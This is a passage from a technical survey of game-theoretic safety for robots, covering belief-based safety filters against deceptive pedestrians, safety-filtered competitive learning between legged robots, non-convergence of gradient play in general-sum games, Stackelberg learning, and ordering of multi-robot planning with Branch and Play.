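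V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d in D(x, b) of V(x′, b′) }

where x′ is the next physical state and b′ is the belief after the car has observed the person's action.

This leaves the adversary fewer actions to choose from, but each action now also affects what the car believes, so the adversary can gain by deceiving it. In one simulated trial, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements to hide their type. When the car steered left, the person moved in a direction that only a pedestrian could. Since a pedestrian can't turn back quickly, the car could then safely pass in front.

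The car never rules out a type permanently. If a type's probability rises above the threshold again, its actions return to D(x, b), and the equation accounts for this. With a threshold of zero, every type always counts, which gives the original worst case.

The guarantee now depends on the *inference hypothesis*, the assumption that the person's next action is always one that some type above the threshold could take. The designer again needs a model of the other agent, and that model can be wrong. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 simulated trials that ended in failure, with learned policies and 18 state variables. The figures in brackets also count trials in which the car ran out of time.

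| Simulated person | Car assumes the likeliest type | Car always allows for every type | Deception Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive, obeys the hypothesis | 40.7 (40.7) | 22.3 (84.6) | 5.7 (5.9) |
| Deceptive, can violate it | 62.5 (62.5) | 8.1 (84.4) | 36.4 (36.4) |
| Adversarial, ignores beliefs | 5.2 (5.2) | 7.4 (81.2) | 1.0 (1.5) |
| Heads for a goal, with some noise | 10.3 (10.3) | 5.2 (54.5) | 0.5 (0.7) |

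The most cautious car left more than half of its trials unfinished, even when the person was just trying to get somewhere. The Deception Game car nearly always finished, but it failed more than four times as often as the most cautious car when the person could violate the hypothesis.

The cautious car's own failures must instead come from errors in the networks or from starts where safety was impossible, because an exact policy that allows for every type never fails from a safe start. Hu and colleagues also solved a version with five state variables on a grid. In that version, neither car failed while the hypothesis held, and the Deception Game car took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for the cautious car. When the person could act like a type to which the car assigned only 5% probability, the Deception Game car failed in 3.3% of trials, while the cautious car still never failed.

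The method also works with a neural network that predicts traffic, although the test covered a single intersection. The network's 64 predictions made up most of a state with 200 variables.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) measured how often wrong inferences cause failures in the 18-variable problem. A belief-based filter failed in 438 of 20,000 simulated runs, and in 338 of those failures the person had acted outside the inferred limits. Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would hold. The classifier rejected about 5% of starting states, for which the car could hand control to a human driver. Of 20,000 runs from the remaining states, 107 failed, and the certified safety level rose from 97.34% to 99.21%. This certificate comes from conformal prediction with one fixed simulated opponent, so a more skilful deceiver could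 cause more failures.

### Competing inside a safety filter

In a contest, the other robot tries to make the controller lose, but it also has to protect itself. Wu and colleagues study a game in which two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

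The *Safety to Competence* method separates this contest from the safety game. In the first stage, MAGICS trains a fallback policy and a critic against an opponent that only tries to make the robot fail. In the second, two robots learn to score against each other while filters built from these networks correct their actions. The filters stay on when the robots are deployed. To keep training stable, each robot plays some games against older versions of the two policies.

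The theory assumes *perfect* filters, which leave every safe action unchanged and replace every unsafe one with a safe one. An action is safe if it keeps the robot in its largest safe set whatever the opponent does. Wu and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium of the game with these filters applied is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game when both players are limited to safe policies.

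To prove this, suppose one player could do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. The filter wouldn't change any of that policy's actions, so the player could have made the same switch in the filtered game and gained just as much. But the filtered game was at an equilibrium, so no player could gain by switching policies.

The restriction to safe policies matters because a reckless rival may exploit a robot that learned only against careful rivals. Suppose a defending robot can hang back or step across, and its rival can approach carefully or dash. The table gives the defender's payoff.

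| Defender | Careful approach | Reckless dash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hangs back | 0 | −1 |
| Steps across | −0.5 | 1 |

The rival's dash is unsafe because a defender stepping across would force the rival off the field. A perfect filter therefore removes the dash, and hanging back becomes the defender's best policy. But hanging back loses every time against an unfiltered rival that dashes. A defender that hung back at random 60% of the time would guarantee an average of −0.2 whichever approach the rival took.

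In simulation, Wu and colleagues compared their policies with eight alternatives from standard safe reinforcement learning. Four of these learned without a filter, for instance with a penalty for each safety violation, and the other four were the same policies with the Safety to Competence filter added afterwards. Safety to Competence won 76.5% of its games, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. It avoided a safety violation in 90.0% of its games, so the learned filter still makes errors. Wu and colleagues leave open how far such errors move the players from an equilibrium.

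They also measured exploitability by taking each policy's strongest opponent from a fixed pool and subtracting that opponent's share of losses from its share of wins. This net win rate was 0.11 against Safety to Competence and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the alternatives. If we ignore draws, the strongest opponent won about 56% of its games against Safety to Competence and at least 77% against the others. The pool included unfiltered policies, so the test included some reckless play.

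However, a fixed pool favours its best method, here Safety to Competence, because the alternatives have to face it while it faces nothing stronger. The 0.11 is only a lower bound on exploitability, and a newly trained opponent might do much better.

Adding the filter after training raised the alternatives' safe rates by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. These policies had learned without a filter, so they kept proposing unsafe moves that the filter had to correct. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter reduced one alternative's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% and barely changed its safe rate.

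A real robot then played the attack-and-defence game against a person, with ten trials in each role. Using Safety to Competence, the robot scored in seven trials as the attacker and avoided a violation in eight. As the defender, it held out in seven and avoided a violation in nine. The best alternative scored in five and held out in six, but chance could easily produce that gap in so few trials. The person reached higher average peak speeds against Safety to Competence than against any alternative, so it may have faced a harder test.

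### Equilibria that repel the players

Both games in Safety to Competence are zero-sum, but most encounters between robots and people are not, because both sides lose in a collision and both may gain if one gives way. The MAGICS theorem doesn't cover these encounters, because it applies only when the two actors' payoffs are exact opposites.

Suppose that two racing drivers choose how far to exceed a reference speed, by θ and ψ, and that each wants to exceed it by twice as much as the other. Their payoffs are

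J₁ = −½(θ − 2ψ)² and J₂ = −½(ψ − 2θ)²

The only Nash equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. If both drivers follow their own gradients with a step size of 0.1, the difference between θ and ψ shrinks by 30% per step, but their sum grows by 10%. If both start at 0.01, they exceed 130 after 100 steps. Training reaches the equilibrium only if it starts with θ = −ψ, which has zero probability with a random start.

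A faster second player doesn't help. Let a₁ and a₂ be the curvatures of the players' payoffs in their own parameters, and let b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly each player's gradient responds to the other's move. The determinant of the Jacobian is then

τ(a₁a₂ − b₁b₂)

and it must be positive for the equilibrium to be stable. In a zero-sum game, b₂ = −b₁, so the determinant is positive at every strict Nash equilibrium. For the drivers, a₁a₂ is 1 and b₁b₂ is 4, so the determinant is negative at every τ.

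In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) found the same problem in control. They studied linear-quadratic games in which each player has its own cost, and proved that every point where all the gradients vanish is a Nash equilibrium, so training can't come to rest at a false solution. But an equilibrium can be a saddle point of the training process, which attracts from some directions and repels in others. Players that start at random near such an equilibrium will almost surely move away from it, however small their steps are.

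To see how often this happens, Mazumdar and colleagues generated two-player games with two state variables, drawing 1,000 random systems for each choice of costs and controls. Depending on that choice, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that repels the players. In two of these games, players that started near the equilibrium moved away and settled into a cycle, and their average strategy was not an equilibrium either. The systems were random matrices rather than models of robots, so 25% is not an estimate for real problems.

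In zero-sum linear-quadratic games, by contrast, gradient steps always converge if they are small enough and start close enough to the equilibrium. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves global convergence for methods in which one player leads.

Some games without opposed payoffs also have convergence guarantees. Hambly, Xu and Yang proved in 2023 that *natural* policy gradients, which rescale each step by its effect on the policy's behaviour, converge globally in linear-quadratic games with any number of players and a fixed length. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) lists this result alongside many for *potential games*. In a potential game, when one player changes its policy alone, a shared function changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Players who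 each improve their own payoff are therefore all raising the same function, and with small enough steps they can't go round in circles.

The racing drivers have such a function, −½θ² + 2θψ − ½ψ², but it has no upper bound, so they speed up forever. If their cars could exceed the reference speed by at most 1, both drivers would end up at that limit, which is another Nash equilibrium but an unsafe one.

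### What a leader can still achieve

The drivers' original equilibrium becomes stable if one of them leads. The second driver's best reply to θ is ψ = 2θ. A leader that takes this into account follows the total derivative

dJ₁/dθ = ∂J₁/∂θ + 2 ∂J₁/∂ψ = 3(θ − 2ψ)

while the follower keeps its plain gradient. The Jacobian now has trace 3 − τ and determinant 9τ, so training converges to θ = ψ = 0 whenever the follower learns more than three times as fast as the leader.

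Fiez and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this. If the follower's best reply is locally stable and the leader's learning rate becomes negligible compared with the follower's, players that start close enough to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium converge to it. Fiez and colleagues also bound the probability that the players end up far from the equilibrium after a finite number of steps.

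When payoffs are not opposed, there is no such assurance further away. Fiez and colleagues warn that training can settle into a cycle or at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. An engineer who sees training converge therefore has to check whether it has reached a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Both players must also accept their roles as leader and follower. A simulator can enforce these roles during training, but a person on a road may not know that the robot is planning as the leader. If the follower always has a single best reply, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. The follower may do better or worse than in a Nash equilibrium, so two robots may both try to lead.

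### Many robots and the order of play

With more than two players, a leader can no longer rely on a single best reply. If several followers move at once, they respond with an equilibrium of the game among themselves, and that game may have more than one equilibrium. The players could instead move one after another, but then someone has to choose the order, and eight robots can move in 40,320 orders.

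In worst-case safety, the controller has to go first, but when robots cooperate, the order is a design choice. In *Who Plays First?*, Hu, Dragotto and colleagues (2024) let a regulator, such as an air traffic controller, choose the order that minimizes the robots' total cost.

The robots plan in a given order. Each plans its path once, treating the paths of the robots before it as fixed obstacles. The first robot can ignore the rest because they will avoid it. The resulting paths form a local Stackelberg equilibrium if each follower can still avoid collisions when the leader changes its path slightly. Planning time grows linearly with the number of robots.

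To find the best order, the algorithm, *Branch and Play*, starts with only the first place filled. The robots without a place avoid those that have one but ignore each other. Filling another place gives the remaining robots one more path to avoid, which can't lower the total cost if every robot plans optimally. A partial order's cost is therefore a lower bound on the cost of every full order that begins the same way. If this bound is higher than the cost of a complete solution, the algorithm discards all those orders. It also skips comparisons between robots whose paths don't conflict.

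Hu and colleagues prove that this search finds the best order if the bounds are exact. In the worst case, the number of orders it has to try still grows factorially. The fast planner in their experiments finds only locally optimal paths, so the bounds can be wrong and the proof doesn't strictly apply. The table gives averages from 100 simulated trials with six aircraft on collision courses. A trial counted as a time-out if the last aircraft took more than 55 seconds to arrive.

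| Method | Total cost | Last arrival (seconds) | Time-outs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branch and Play | 2.00 | 22.2 | 2% |
| First come, first served | 2.43 | 31.8 | 9% |
| Random order | 2.55 | 33.6 | 20% |
| Approximate Nash equilibrium, no order | 8.73 | 50.9 | 96% |

Even a random order was far better than none. Without one, every aircraft adjusts to every other and none has clear priority. The gap grew with the number of aircraft. The Nash method timed out in 36% of trials with four aircraft and 64% with five.

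The method requires the robots to interact only by avoiding collisions, with each pair sharing the same collision penalty. It doesn't cover a race or a touchdown game, where one robot gains by blocking another. The robots must also share their plans and obey the regulator. In a test with four small trucks at a model roundabout, the regulator made one truck give way to two that were about to enter, contrary to normal traffic rules. This saved the group time, but a human driver might have refused to give way.
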